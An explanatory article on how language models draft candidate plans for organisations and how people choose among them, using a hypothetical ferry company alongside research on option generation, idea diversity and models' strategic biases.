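# AI-drafted options in organisational planning and how people choose among them

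## What does it mean for AI to draft the options and people to choose?

An organisation plans with AI-drafted options when it describes its situation to a language model, gets back a short list of candidate plans, and leaves the choice among them to a person or a board. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word should come next. This is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents and write plans on request. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that earlier software could not do this kind of planning because strategists read news, market reports and users' stories and produce memos, plans and speeches, and until recently computers handled such open-ended text badly.

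In a small demonstration in their paper, Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, for three events that could make business schools obsolete. It named AI systems that teach better than the schools do, employers who care more about practical skills than degrees, and students who prefer short online credentials. They then asked how a business school could thrive in a world of AI teaching, and got a six-point plan that included partnerships with AI companies and retraining for the faculty. They judged most of this to be about what an MBA student could produce, though the student would need days. They could also keep asking for more scenarios, although the answers eventually became somewhat repetitive. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the demonstration shows how the procedure works but not the quality to expect today.

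An option is a course of action described fully enough for someone to compare it with others and choose it. The option set is the list that reaches the person who decides, which may be shorter than the list the model wrote. The chooser is the person or body with the right to decide, such as a manager, a board or a military commander. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay that opens a 2026 special issue of the journal Strategy Science, uses the term "tactical recommender" for a machine that proposes options within a frame people have set and leaves the decision to them.

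### The steps of a planning decision

The usual way of dividing up a decision comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and organisation theorist, who named three phases in 1960. Intelligence, in the military sense of the word, is searching for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice is selecting one of them. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quote these definitions and Simon's remark that the phases closely follow three questions the philosopher John Dewey asked in 1910: what is the problem, what are the alternatives, and which alternative is best?

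A finer division than Simon's three phases helps when describing AI-drafted plans. Someone first frames the problem by deciding what it is, what counts as success and which kinds of solution are admissible. The next steps are generating options, evaluating them, choosing one, refining it and carrying it out. Framing is part of Simon's intelligence phase. His design phase includes both generating and analysing options, but it is useful to separate them because a model could be good at writing plans and bad at judging them. Csaszar and colleagues accordingly ran two studies, one in which a model wrote business plans and another in which a model assessed them. Carrying out a plan falls outside Simon's three phases, though he later added a fourth, the review of past choices.

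Real decisions do not follow these steps in order, as Simon recognised. Designing an option may turn up facts that reopen the question of what the problem is, and each phase contains smaller decisions with phases of their own, which he called "wheels within wheels". Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, studied 25 decision processes and kept the sequence, but found that outside events and internal politics repeatedly disrupted it. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, went further and doubted that many decisions have an identifiable moment of choice, or that an observer can separate one decision from the others connected to it. They also relay a suspicion that the evidence for tidy stages may be skewed, because researchers interviewed managers after the fact with questions built around stages,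 and the managers may have remembered events as more orderly than they were.

*Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making* (Nutt and Wilson, 2010) describes the organisation theorist James March's picture of some organisations as collections of ready-made solutions that people attach to decisions as they arise. AI drafting could make this problem worse, because a tool that writes plans in seconds makes it easy to ask for options before anyone has agreed on the problem to be solved.

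The steps are a simplification, but they are useful for identifying which part of the work a machine has taken over. Gorry and Morton used Simon's phases this way, calling a phase structured if someone could write down a rule for it. In a simple warehouse, every phase of reordering stock is structured. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to buy, and the computer chooses the order without help. When a problem is hard to find but easy to solve, they proposed that a manager and a computer look for it together and that the computer do the rest. When no phase has a rule, as with a merger or a new product, they thought a computer could only supply data and useful ways of displaying it.

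Language models do not fit Gorry and Morton's scheme, which left design work to managers when no rule existed for it. Nobody has written down a rule for inventing merger strategies, yet a model will draft five on request. Those drafts come without the assurance that a well-understood formula gives in the warehouse.

### Strategic plans and operational plans

A hypothetical ferry company runs six ageing ships between the mainland and four islands, and it has money for one major commitment in the coming decade. Its board must decide how to spend that money. Its duty manager decides every week which ship covers which sailing and what to do when a ship breaks down.

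The board's decision is strategic and the duty manager's is operational. Gorry and Morton took this contrast from Robert Anthony, whose 1965 classification of managerial work runs from strategic planning, through the supervision of how managers use resources, to operational control. Strategic planning sets an organisation's objectives and the resources and policies for reaching them. A few senior people do it, rarely the same way twice, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether they did it well. Operational control ensures that specific tasks get done efficiently, and leaves less room for judgement because others have already set the goals and resources.

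Nutt and Wilson add that strategic decisions are large, expensive and hard to reverse once money and people are committed, and that they rarely have one best answer. Strategic decisions also limit the operational decisions that follow. If the ferry board buys one big ship instead of two small ones, the duty manager will have fewer ways to cover a breakdown for as long as that ship is in service.

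Whether a decision is strategic is a separate question from how structured it is. Gorry and Morton's examples of structured strategic decisions include an oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines, where they expected a simulation of the costs to largely determine the answer. Job-shop scheduling, which means deciding which job goes on which machine and when, was operational, yet in 1971 it still depended on human judgement. The ferry board's problem is partly structured. A spreadsheet can compare fuel and crew costs for different ships, but it cannot determine how much a winter service to the smallest island is worth.

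The distinction matters most for evidence. A researcher could test whether a model drafts better weekly schedules than the duty manager by running both kinds for a few months and counting the late sailings. But the ferry operator cannot run two fleets for twenty-five years to compare them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that feedback in strategy is slow, causes are hard to trace, and the objective itself is less well defined. Researchers who study strategic plans therefore often use stand-ins for success. Csaszar and colleagues, for instance, compared business plans by the interest they drew from investors, which is not the same as the profit a business later makes. *Can AI Do Strategy?* forecasts that AI will enter strategy first where organisations can measure its performance, whether or not the reasoning there is deep.

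This affects what anyone can know about choosers as well as plans. Selection accuracy is the correlation between how good an option looks to the chooser and how good it turns out to be. The duty manager could calculate it for weekly schedules from a season's records. The board can't do the same for fleets, because it will see only the outcome of the option it took and not how the others would have turned out.

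### What the model drafts and what the board does with it

Suppose the operator's planning officer gives a language model a page on the ships, the routes and the budget, and asks for four ways to renew the fleet. The reply might run, in shortened form:

1. Refit. Overhaul all six ships so that they can sail for another ten years, and put off buying anything new.
2. Two small ships. Replace the two oldest vessels with new ones of the same size and keep the present timetable.
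3. One large ship. Put a single big ferry on the busiest route, retire the two oldest vessels, and run fewer sailings with more room on each.
4. Charter. Lease second-hand ships for five years and spend the capital on piers that any later fleet can use.

A usable draft would give each option a cost range, a timetable and a main risk, because a board cannot compare options from their headings alone.

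The board now has a set of options, and people carry out the remaining steps. The chief engineer says whether the hulls can last another ten years. The finance director checks the cost ranges against quotations from shipyards. The islands' councils will lobby for frequent sailings, and the freight customers will lobby for deck space. Nutt and Wilson count such political pressure among the ordinary features of strategic decisions. If the board chooses the two small ships, it then refines the plan, perhaps by ordering one first and committing to the second only after the first has been in service for a winter. Contracts, crew training and a new maintenance schedule follow. At any point, a shipyard's price could send everyone back to the list of options or to the original question.

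The planning officer originally asked how to renew the fleet, so every option on the list has the company running ships to all four islands. No option involves handing a route to a neighbouring operator or asking the regional government to accept a thinner winter timetable. A different request would have produced a different list, but the board might not notice this, since it sees the options and may never see the request. Nutt and Wilson, drawing on the management writers Peter Drucker and Karl Weick, hold that decision making in organisations is as much about defining the question as about answering it. In the ferry case, the planning officer defined the question in one sentence before the model wrote anything.

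### Three ways it can go wrong

The options may be poor. The refit plan depends on its assumption about the hulls, and if the surveyor's report was not in the planning officer's page, the model could not take it into account. The paragraph describing the plan would read just as smoothly either way. Csaszar and colleagues worry more generally that a model trained on broad data may miss what is peculiar to one firm. They also report a deeper objection, that a program built to predict words may be poorly suited to working out how an action would bring about a future that does not yet exist. Careful choosing offers limited protection, because if all four plans are bad, the board can at best reject them all, and it may not do so under time pressure.

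The options may also be too alike. Because language models learn from past text, Csaszar and colleagues see a risk that they reproduce conventional strategies and so reduce the variety of ideas. This likeness, called homogeneity, can occur within one list or across many users. In the ferry list, refitting and chartering are both ways of postponing the purchase of new ships, so the four options contain perhaps three ideas. Across users, a dozen ferry companies with similar fleets and similar requests could receive much the same list. That may do little harm to operators that each serve their own islands, but it is more serious for firms that compete, since a strategy that every rival has also received gives none of them an advantage.

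Finally, the list may bias the people who read it, even if the options are good and varied. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to whatever they saw first when they make a judgement or search for options. A director who might have proposed merging with the neighbouring operator instead spends the meeting on whether two small ships are better than one large one. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs, as when the finance director accepts a cost range because it arrived in a neat table. Anchoring can happen whoever wrote the list, while automation bias depends on a machine having produced it. A better model would not obviously fix either problem, and a more polished list could give the board less reason to look beyond it.

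Some early evidence suggests that reading a model's output changes how people think about a strategic problem. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026), in which people worked on such a problem with or without a language model and with or without time pressure. Those with the model took in more aspects of the problem but understood each less deeply, and their foresight, the ability to predict which course of action would turn out better, did not improve. Kanis and colleagues also warn of information overload and of a weaker sense that the analysis is one's own. A weaker sense of ownership would be a practical problem for the ferry board, whose members will have to defend the plan to the islands for years after the meeting.

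## How did organisations generate options before language models?

Decades before language models, researchers found that people making decisions in organisations consider very few options. Much of decision support, the procedures and software that help people reach a decision, was designed to make them consider more.

### How few options people consider

Paul Nutt, an American management researcher, spent about twenty years collecting decisions from medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 of them, ranging from developing a radar to dropping a bank's Saturday service. Nutt interviewed the main participants, including whoever was responsible, and reconstructed the steps they had taken. According to Ohio State University's description of a slightly larger version of the database, a top official in each organisation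 chose the decision to be studied and named two executives who knew it well. Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it into practice and was still using it two years later, and about half failed by that measure.

Managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of the decisions. When they did, the success rate was 70 per cent, against 56 per cent otherwise. In 223 of the 356 cases the managers settled on a solution early and considered no other.

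In one of Nutt's cases, during an energy crisis, another company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump if it would develop a key part, the heat wheel. The manufacturer worked on the wheel for eight years without finding a suitable material. The chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without the wheel, and nobody asked what product would go well with the air-conditioning business. Ready-made ideas of this kind were the most common starting point, in 37 per cent of Nutt's cases. Organisations fully adopted only 42 per cent of the resulting solutions, compared with 58 per cent when managers began by stating the result they wanted.

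These are correlations. Nutt did not assign managers at random to consider one option or several, so the 14-point gap is not necessarily the effect of adding an option. Managers with more time and better staff may both develop more options and find it easier to see a decision through. The measure of success is also narrow, since it counts a completed merger as a success even if the merged company does badly.

 

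The habit is better documented than the harm it does. An earlier analysis of 168 decisions, Nutt's *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), likewise found that managers often imposed a finished idea and seldom succeeded with it. They rarely combined useful practices from several sources, although that approach had the best record. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Stop Jumping to Solutions!* describes senior executives who settle quickly on a couple of options and spend most of their time comparing them. Nutt argues that managers want to look decisive and dislike uncertainty, and that a specific answer helps with both.

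### How many good options people miss

Nutt's managers might have thought of more options if they had tried. The psychologist Charles Gettys tested this idea at the University of Oklahoma by asking people to think of as many options as they could. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes the experiments for the US Office of Naval Research. The work also led to a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

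In the main experiment, students played representatives on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They wrote down every action that came to mind, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, sorted them into broad strategies and variations on each, and had other people rate their quality. The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which about 2.5 were good enough to be serious candidates. The pooled list contained 25 actions of that quality. Nearly two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time, but only 7 per cent suggested the top-rated action, improving the trolley and local transit services.

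In a follow-up, the students underestimated how much they had missed, typically guessing that two or three good solutions remained. Gettys attributed both the omissions and the underestimate to memory, arguing that people could not retrieve the missing actions and, because nothing else came to mind, assumed their lists were nearly complete.

Paying students for good ideas made no appreciable difference. Letting them return to the problem a week later mostly produced variations on what they had already written. Pooling two people's separate lists helped, but pairs who worked together did not do significantly better than one person alone. Training in analysing and defining a problem also led to a wider variety of actions.

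The effect of expertise was harder to assess. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. They suggested about 33 actions each on average, 26 of them distinct. But graduate students also outperformed undergraduates on a problem where their expertise should not have mattered. The graduate students scored about twice as high as the undergraduates on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for many different uses of an object, so the researchers attributed the difference to that ability and did not settle whether expertise also helped.

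A pooled list will nearly always be better than one person's, and the ratings were opinions about actions nobody had tried. A parking committee also has less at stake than a company's board. Even so, the students' confidence in their short lists is a reason not to rely on a planner's feeling that there are no options beyond the obvious ones.

### Starting from objectives

In another of Gettys's experiments, students prompted with a general strategy could usually think of specific ways to carry it out, but those prompted with a specific action rarely worked back to the strategy behind it. They therefore missed other ways to carry out that strategy.

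In the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's method of value-focused thinking, people define the decision, then identify the complete set of objectives, and only then create alternatives (Keeney, 2021). To identify the objectives, they list what they want from the decision and ask why each item matters. The ferry company's chief engineer might ask for new engines because they would break down less often, and breakdowns matter because islanders need to reach the mainland hospital. Reliable access to the hospital is the objective, and new engines are one means to it.

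The group then takes each objective in turn and asks what would serve it best if nothing else mattered. For access to the hospital, that might be a fast launch on call day and night, and for moving freight cheaply, a cargo barge twice a week. Finally, the group combines and adjusts these ideas until it has options that serve several objectives, such as a smaller passenger fleet with a launch for emergencies. The group would have found none of these ideas by starting from the planning officer's original question, which was how to renew the fleet.

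Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, support using objectives to create alternatives with five empirical studies of decisions that mattered to people personally. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, a 2016 study, found that prompting people with objectives could substitute for experience in some kinds of decision. Part of the improvement came from people considering more objectives as they created alternatives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite earlier work by Nutt on organisations, which found that firms often judged strategic options by too few criteria and that a wider set led to better decisions.

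Value-focused thinking still needs people who can say what they want. The islands' councils and the finance director may never agree on how much a winter sailing is worth. Nutt also warns that an objective beyond an organisation's means can frustrate the people who have to meet it.

### Scenario planning and decision conferences

Scenario planning starts from the future a plan will have to face. Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the early 1970s, when its planners considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. A common version begins with a decision and a list of outside forces that could affect it. The planners pick two forces that are important and uncertain, and combine the extremes of each to get four possible worlds. They describe each world briefly, test the existing options in all four, and look for new options for the worlds where those fail.

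For the ferry board, the two uncertainties might be the price of fuel and the islands' population. One large ship looks sensible if the population grows, but it could sail half empty for decades if young families leave. The board might then add an option to charter a large ship first and buy it only if passenger numbers pass an agreed level. The method is good at exposing a plan that depends on one forecast, but four stories cannot cover everything that might happen, and Shell's experience is a single case.

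A decision conference brings together the people with a stake in a decision, usually for two or three days, with a neutral facilitator. Decision analysts developed the format in the late 1970s. The group agrees on its options and criteria, scores each option on each criterion, and weights each criterion. An analyst enters the judgements into a model and shows the results on a screen. When the ranking surprises someone, the group looks for the judgement that caused it and either corrects that judgement or changes its mind. The group can also use the scores to find new options. If chartering scores well on flexibility but badly on reliability, someone may propose buying one new ship and chartering another.

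Gettys's results suggest that participants should write their own lists of options before the conference begins, since pairs who worked together did no better than individuals. The meeting may help more with carrying out the plan than with listing options. In Nutt's cases, when managers gave a task force of affected people a role in the decision, 80 per cent of the decisions lasted two years. Managers did this in only 18 per cent of cases, because it took time and seemed to mean giving up control.

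### The military planning process

Armed forces made producing several options a routine staff duty. In the US Army, the staff first analyses the mission to establish its goal, the time and troops available, and any restrictions. It then develops courses of action, the military term for complete candidate plans. The officers compare the strength of the two sides, generate broad ideas, assign forces to them, and write each one up with a sketch. They then war-game each plan, playing it through move by move against an opponent's likely reactions. They compare the surviving plans, and the commander chooses one, changes it or sends the staff back to work. More recently, the US Air Force has run trials in which AI tools draft the courses of action.

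Before war-gaming, each course of action has to pass five tests:

- Feasible: the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has.
- Acceptable: the likely gain justifies the cost and risk.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent and guidance.
- Distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other courses of action.
- Complete: it covers the whole operation, including who does what, when, where and why, up to the intended end.

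The tests raise practical objections to the ferry list. The refit is not feasible if the hulls cannot last ten years. A single large ship may be unacceptable if one breakdown would strand the busiest island. Four headings without timetables or crews would fail the completeness test.

The distinguishable test compares the plans with one another, whereas the other tests assess each plan alone. It stops a staff from presenting one plan three times with small changes. But officers judge what counts as a significant difference, and a staff that already has a favourite can still add two weak plans that differ enough to pass. The procedure also takes trained people and time, which a headquarters under attack may not have.

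### Modelling to generate alternatives

When planners can write a problem as equations, they can calculate how different two plans are and use optimisation software to find the cheapest plan that meets the stated requirements. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) argued in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that relying on this plan is a problem in public planning, because the equations leave out important issues that are hard to quantify, unknown, or not yet disclosed by the decision makers. Many other plans may score almost as well on the issues in the model yet differ drastically from the cheapest one, and one of them could be much better on the issues left out.

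They therefore proposed using the software to produce a small set of plans that are feasible, good on the modelled issues and very different from each other. Their method, which they named Hop, Skip and Jump, works as follows:

1. Find the best plan in the ordinary way.
2. Decide how much worse than the best a plan may be, for example 5 per cent more expensive.
3. Within that limit, find the plan that makes the least use of whatever the first plan used.
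4. Repeat, moving away from all the plans found so far, until nothing substantially new appears.

Suppose the ferry company needs at least 100 seats. Let x be the number of seats on large ferries, which cost 10 per seat, and y the number on small ferries, which cost 11 per seat. The problem is to minimise 10x + 11y, where x + y is at least 100 and neither x nor y is negative. Large ferries are cheaper per seat, so the optimum is x = 100 and y = 0, at a cost of 1,000. An analyst who stopped there would recommend only large ferries.

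The first plan used only large-ferry seats, so the search for a different plan minimises their number, x, within the new cost limit. With exactly 100 seats, y equals 100 − x, and the cost is 10x + 11(100 − x), or 1,100 − x. A 5 per cent allowance raises the limit to 1,050, so x can fall to 50, while a 10 per cent allowance raises it to 1,100 and x can fall to zero.

| Extra cost allowed | Cost | Seats on large ferries | Seats on small ferries |
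|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,050 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 0 | 100 |

The company can have the opposite fleet for 10 per cent more. The equations leave out breakdowns, shallow harbours and how a small ship handles a winter swell. The board can now ask whether those matters are worth the extra 100. Seeing only the cheapest plan would not have prompted that question.

The result depends on the prices. If small-ferry seats cost 20 each instead of 11, a 10 per cent allowance would move only ten seats from large ships to small ones, and the opposite fleet would cost twice as much as the cheapest. The board would then know it had little room for a different plan, at least within this model.

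Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried the method on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. It produced plans that did well on the modelled objectives but had drastically different patterns of land use. Chang, Brill and Hopkins then extended the method to a wastewater treatment system, using a form of optimisation that can handle whole-number choices, such as how many ships to put in a fleet. They also described several other ways of finding plans that are "good and different".

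### What the older methods require and what they guarantee

All these methods require work that a language model does not. Value-focused thinking requires people to state their objectives before they see any options. A decision conference requires senior people to set aside two or three days, and the military process requires a trained staff. Modelling to generate alternatives requires reliable figures and someone who can turn the problem into equations. The planning officer needs only a page of notes and a request to get a list of options from a language model.

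In exchange, the optimisation method gives a mathematical guarantee. In the ferry example, no plan that provides 100 seats for 1,050 or less can use fewer than 50 large-ferry seats. The guarantee holds only if the costs and requirements are right, but anyone can check the calculation. The other methods offer a record of the work people have done, which is weaker than a guarantee. Officers who have followed the military planning process properly have checked every plan against the five tests. After a decision conference, the participants know which scores and weights produced the ranking and have had a chance to dispute them.

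A language model asked for four different plans within budget may well supply them, but nothing in the way it generates text ensures that every plan is affordable or that the plans differ in more than wording. Asking the same model to check its list may catch some errors, but someone still has to verify its answer.

A model may nevertheless help with the failure of memory that Gettys identified. It is trained on the writing of many people, so it could supply options that one planner would not recall, much as pooling did for the students. The benefit depends on how varied its suggestions are.

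The effect of using a model also depends on what the manager would have done without it. Nutt found that managers knew about some of the better methods but seldom used them, partly because they felt short of time and feared looking indecisive or losing control. A ferry company that accepts a model's list instead of holding a decision conference gives up safeguards, but it has less to lose if it would otherwise have adopted the planning officer's first idea, and it may then gain three options it would not have considered.

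## How does an AI system produce a set of candidate plans, and how varied is the set?

The simplest way to get options from a language model is to ask once and take the first reply. A more elaborate system writes dozens of drafts, discards most of them and passes a few to the board. Good options can drop out at every step, and the board usually sees only what is left.

### From the brief to the short list

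Suppose the ferry company builds the elaborate kind. The planning officer starts with a brief containing the ships' ages, the budget, the passenger figures and the surveyor's report. The model has only this material and what it learned in training, so a plan that depends on a missing fact is unlikely to appear. When a company's archive is too long to supply in full, software typically selects the passages that resemble the request. A search for "fleet renewal" might miss a letter in which the neighbouring operator offered to share a route.

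The instruction given to the system narrows the list further, through both its question and its requirements for each option. If every option must include a cost range, the system may leave out plans that are hard to price.

The model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different plans. Each calculation takes account of the text so far, so a draft that opens with engines tends to stay with engines. Suppose the officer runs the request forty times and gets forty drafts.

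Many of the forty drafts will be near-copies, so a program merges them. It usually converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, and treats two drafts as duplicates if their similarity passes a threshold. The program could therefore keep a repeated plan or delete a different one. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of two people who both advised eating more fruit, but in such different words that the similarity was only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, which a model had described in much the same style, scored 0.71. Suppose twenty drafts remain after merging.

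The next step is to check whether the company could carry out each plan. A solver, a program that tests a plan against numerical limits, can do part of this. If the timetable needs 30 crossings a day and one ship can make 7, a plan with four ships provides at most 28, so the solver rejects it. A simulation can run the timetable through a winter of random storms and breakdowns and count the lost sailings. Both depend on the limits someone entered. The regional government might accept 28 crossings in exchange for newer ships, but if the solver has already removed the four-ship plan, nobody will ask the government about it.

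A model then scores the twelve surviving plans, and the order in which it reads them can affect the result. Columbia Business School describes a study in which researchers asked models which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more similar to a third. Across 5,447 prompts, the models picked the set listed first 63 per cent of the time, when an unbiased model would have done so half the time. A larger and simpler version, with 64,800 trials, gave almost the same figure. That task is very different from comparing fleets, but scoring each pair of plans in both orders takes little effort and would expose the problem.

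Finally, the system cuts the list to four. If it keeps the four highest-scoring plans, they could all be versions of the refit, since similar plans tend to get similar scores, and four near-copies give the board little more choice than one. The system could instead group similar plans and keep the best from each group. This preserves more variety, but it may drop the second-best plan overall because it resembles the best.

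People using an ordinary chatbot merge, check and score the plans by eye, or skip those steps. Some companies have built longer chains of AI systems. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a chain at Colgate-Palmolive in which one system looks for unmet needs in consumer data, another writes product concepts and a third simulates consumers' reactions, with people guiding each handover.

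### How optimisation and search programs differ

An optimisation program, like the one that could choose between seats on large and small ferries, returns the best plan under the planner's equations. A search program, such as a chess program, starts from the present situation, tries an action, works out the result from fixed rules and continues from there, dropping less promising sequences of actions. After a breakdown, the duty manager could use one to compare sequences of swapped ships, delayed sailings and cancellations by how many passengers each would strand.

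A language model can describe a plan without calculating its effects. It can therefore suggest options that nobody has modelled, such as handing a route to the neighbouring operator. An optimiser set up to choose between large and small ships could not find that option. But someone has to check any figures in the model's draft, such as a crossing time of forty minutes.

If an optimiser returns the same fleet twice, that fleet is the best one under its equations, but a repeated answer from a language model shows only that the model gives it a high probability. The older method described by Brill, Chang and Hopkins forces each new plan to differ from the previous ones, but ordinary sampling from a language model does not.

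Planners can also combine the programs. A model might turn the officer's notes into equations for a solver and then explain the solution in plain language. The solver's guarantee applies only to the equations, so if the model wrote down the wrong limit, the board gets an exact solution to a different problem from the one the officer described.

### Why repeated requests give similar answers

A hundred people suggesting plans would each draw on a different working life, but a hundred sessions with one model all draw on the same probabilities, which come from training on the combined writing of a great many people. Deng and colleagues argue that this training blends the differences between individuals into a single distribution, so the model's answers tend towards what is typical. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) makes a related point about strategy, attributing both the strengths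 and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things occur in the training data.

A second stage of training can strengthen the tendency towards familiar plans. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. They combine the judgements of many raters, so an unusual plan that a few love may lose to a familiar one that most find acceptable.

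To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model gives three possible plans for the ferry company the probabilities in the second column below. Preference training then triples the weight of the familiar refit relative to the other two. The last column shows the result of raising the temperature setting, which makes the probabilities more equal. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

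| Plan | Before preference training | After preference training | After, at temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit all six ships | 70% | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Buy two small ships | 25% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Give a route to the neighbouring operator | 5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

If the officer makes ten separate requests, the chance of never seeing the third plan is 60 per cent before preference training and 81 per cent after it. The higher temperature lowers it to 52 per cent.

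Raising the temperature works less well in practice than in the table. The software applies the setting to each token rather than to whole plans, so strange words become more likely along with unusual plans. Deng and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from the default of 1.0 to 1.5 and got slightly more variety. At 2.0, the text was often too garbled to classify.

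### A test with fitness products

In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues asked for ten ideas for a fitness product from each of 99 people working alone and from GPT-4o in each of 99 separate sessions. Each person or session produced the ideas one at a time, with the earlier ones in view. To avoid counting the same idea in different words as different ideas, the researchers had a language model label each idea by the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. Portable dumb-bells for holidays, for instance, were labelled as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The scheme had 28 labels, which allowed 810 combinations.

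The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations, and the model's covered 89. But the list from a single model session was about as varied as the list from a single person. For both people and the model, each new idea added about one label that was not already on the list, out of a possible three. Deng and colleagues call this narrowing within a list "fixation", and they found no significant difference in it between people and GPT-4o.

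The gap came mainly from the first idea in each list. The first ideas from ten people covered about 14 labels on average, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered fewer than 9. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, the figure fell to about 4; ten identical ideas would have covered 3. The researchers suggest that newer training methods, which emphasise reliability and following instructions, may push a model towards one preferred starting point, but they did not test this.

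Gettys's students had more good options when he pooled their separate lists. A planning officer who asks a model repeatedly can expect the second and third requests to add something too, but later requests will increasingly return plans already on the list. Deng and colleagues used embeddings to merge near-duplicate ideas. In pools from ten GPT-4o sessions, with 100 ideas each, about 86 per cent of the ideas remained distinct, but in the pool from all 99 sessions only 48 per cent did. For people, the figure stayed at about 99 per cent.

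### Ways to widen the list

Deng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to give the model a persona in each session, a short description of someone whose viewpoint it should adopt. They compared 99 well-known figures from the fitness business, such as the founders of Peloton and Fitbit, with 99 invented ordinary people drawn at random from a public collection. The invented people included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

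The ordinary personas worked better with GPT-4o. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that texts often mention famous founders together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. Each persona needs to give the session a different starting point, but it does not need to be creative. For the ferry company, a school cook on the smallest island and a freight dispatcher might be more useful than two famous shipping magnates.

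As a side effect, the ordinary personas made the lists within a session narrower than they had been without a persona. The persona's description stays in the text that the model reads while it writes the whole list, so the tenth idea from the ink chemist persona may still be about ink.

The second remedy was a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expanded them into full ideas. Starting with short titles leaves less early detail for the model to copy into later ideas. The table shows how many combinations each method covered in up to 990 ideas, using two OpenAI models and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

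| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Titles first, then revision | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Famous personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas, titles first, then revision | 264 | 263 | 274 |

When the researchers used both remedies together, all three models covered more combinations than the people, who covered 208. Another group of people wrote short summaries and then revised them, but their ideas became no more varied. Part of the models' gain may come from a difference in procedure, because they wrote all ten ideas at once under the title-first method. When Deng and colleagues had the model use that method one idea at a time, the combined approach still performed best, but by a smaller margin.

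These scores measure only variety, so a useless product in a new category raises them as much as a good one. A fitness product also takes only a sentence or two to describe, whereas a fleet plan has parts that must fit together. The researchers leave strategic scenario planning to future work. The remedies are still easy enough to try, provided someone checks the more unusual plans they produce.

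A simpler instruction has also worked on a task closer to planning. In a study of ways to reuse waste materials, summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, people told a model after each answer to tackle a different problem and propose a different solution. Independent evaluators rated the solutions about as novel as those from a human crowd. The instruction works only if the model's input includes its earlier answers, so the officer would have to keep the requests in one conversation.

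### "Trendslop"

Varied product ideas do not guarantee varied strategies. Four fleet plans could use different ships and routes and all assume that the company should offer a distinctive service and never the cheapest one. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, an article in Harvard Business Review, looked for preferences of this kind. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, seven choices between opposing strategies:

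- explore new possibilities, or exploit existing capabilities
- centralise decisions, or decentralise them
- plan for the short term, or for the long term
- compete with other firms, or collaborate with them
- make radical changes, or incremental ones
- differentiate, which means offering something distinctive, or commoditise, which means selling a standard product at low cost
- automate jobs, or augment them, which means using technology to help workers do them

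The researchers varied the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording, from an open question to a request for the pros and cons. They expected the models' choices to vary from case to case if the models were responding to the particulars of each one. Rogelberg (2026), writing for Fortune in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations.

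For most of the pairs, the choices clustered on one side, with almost all the models preferring differentiation to commoditisation, augmentation to automation and the long term to the short term. Only the choice between exploring and exploiting divided them noticeably. ChatGPT tended towards exploration, while other models leaned more towards existing capabilities. Rewording the question made little difference. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened these preferences only modestly, according to a summary of the University of Duisburg-Essen study *AI Strategy Consulting*.

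When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended combining two competing strategies, such as offering a distinctive product at the lowest cost. Strategy researchers regard such hybrids as risky because they leave a firm without clear priorities. A hybrid on a short list can also postpone the choice between two other options while appearing to add a third.

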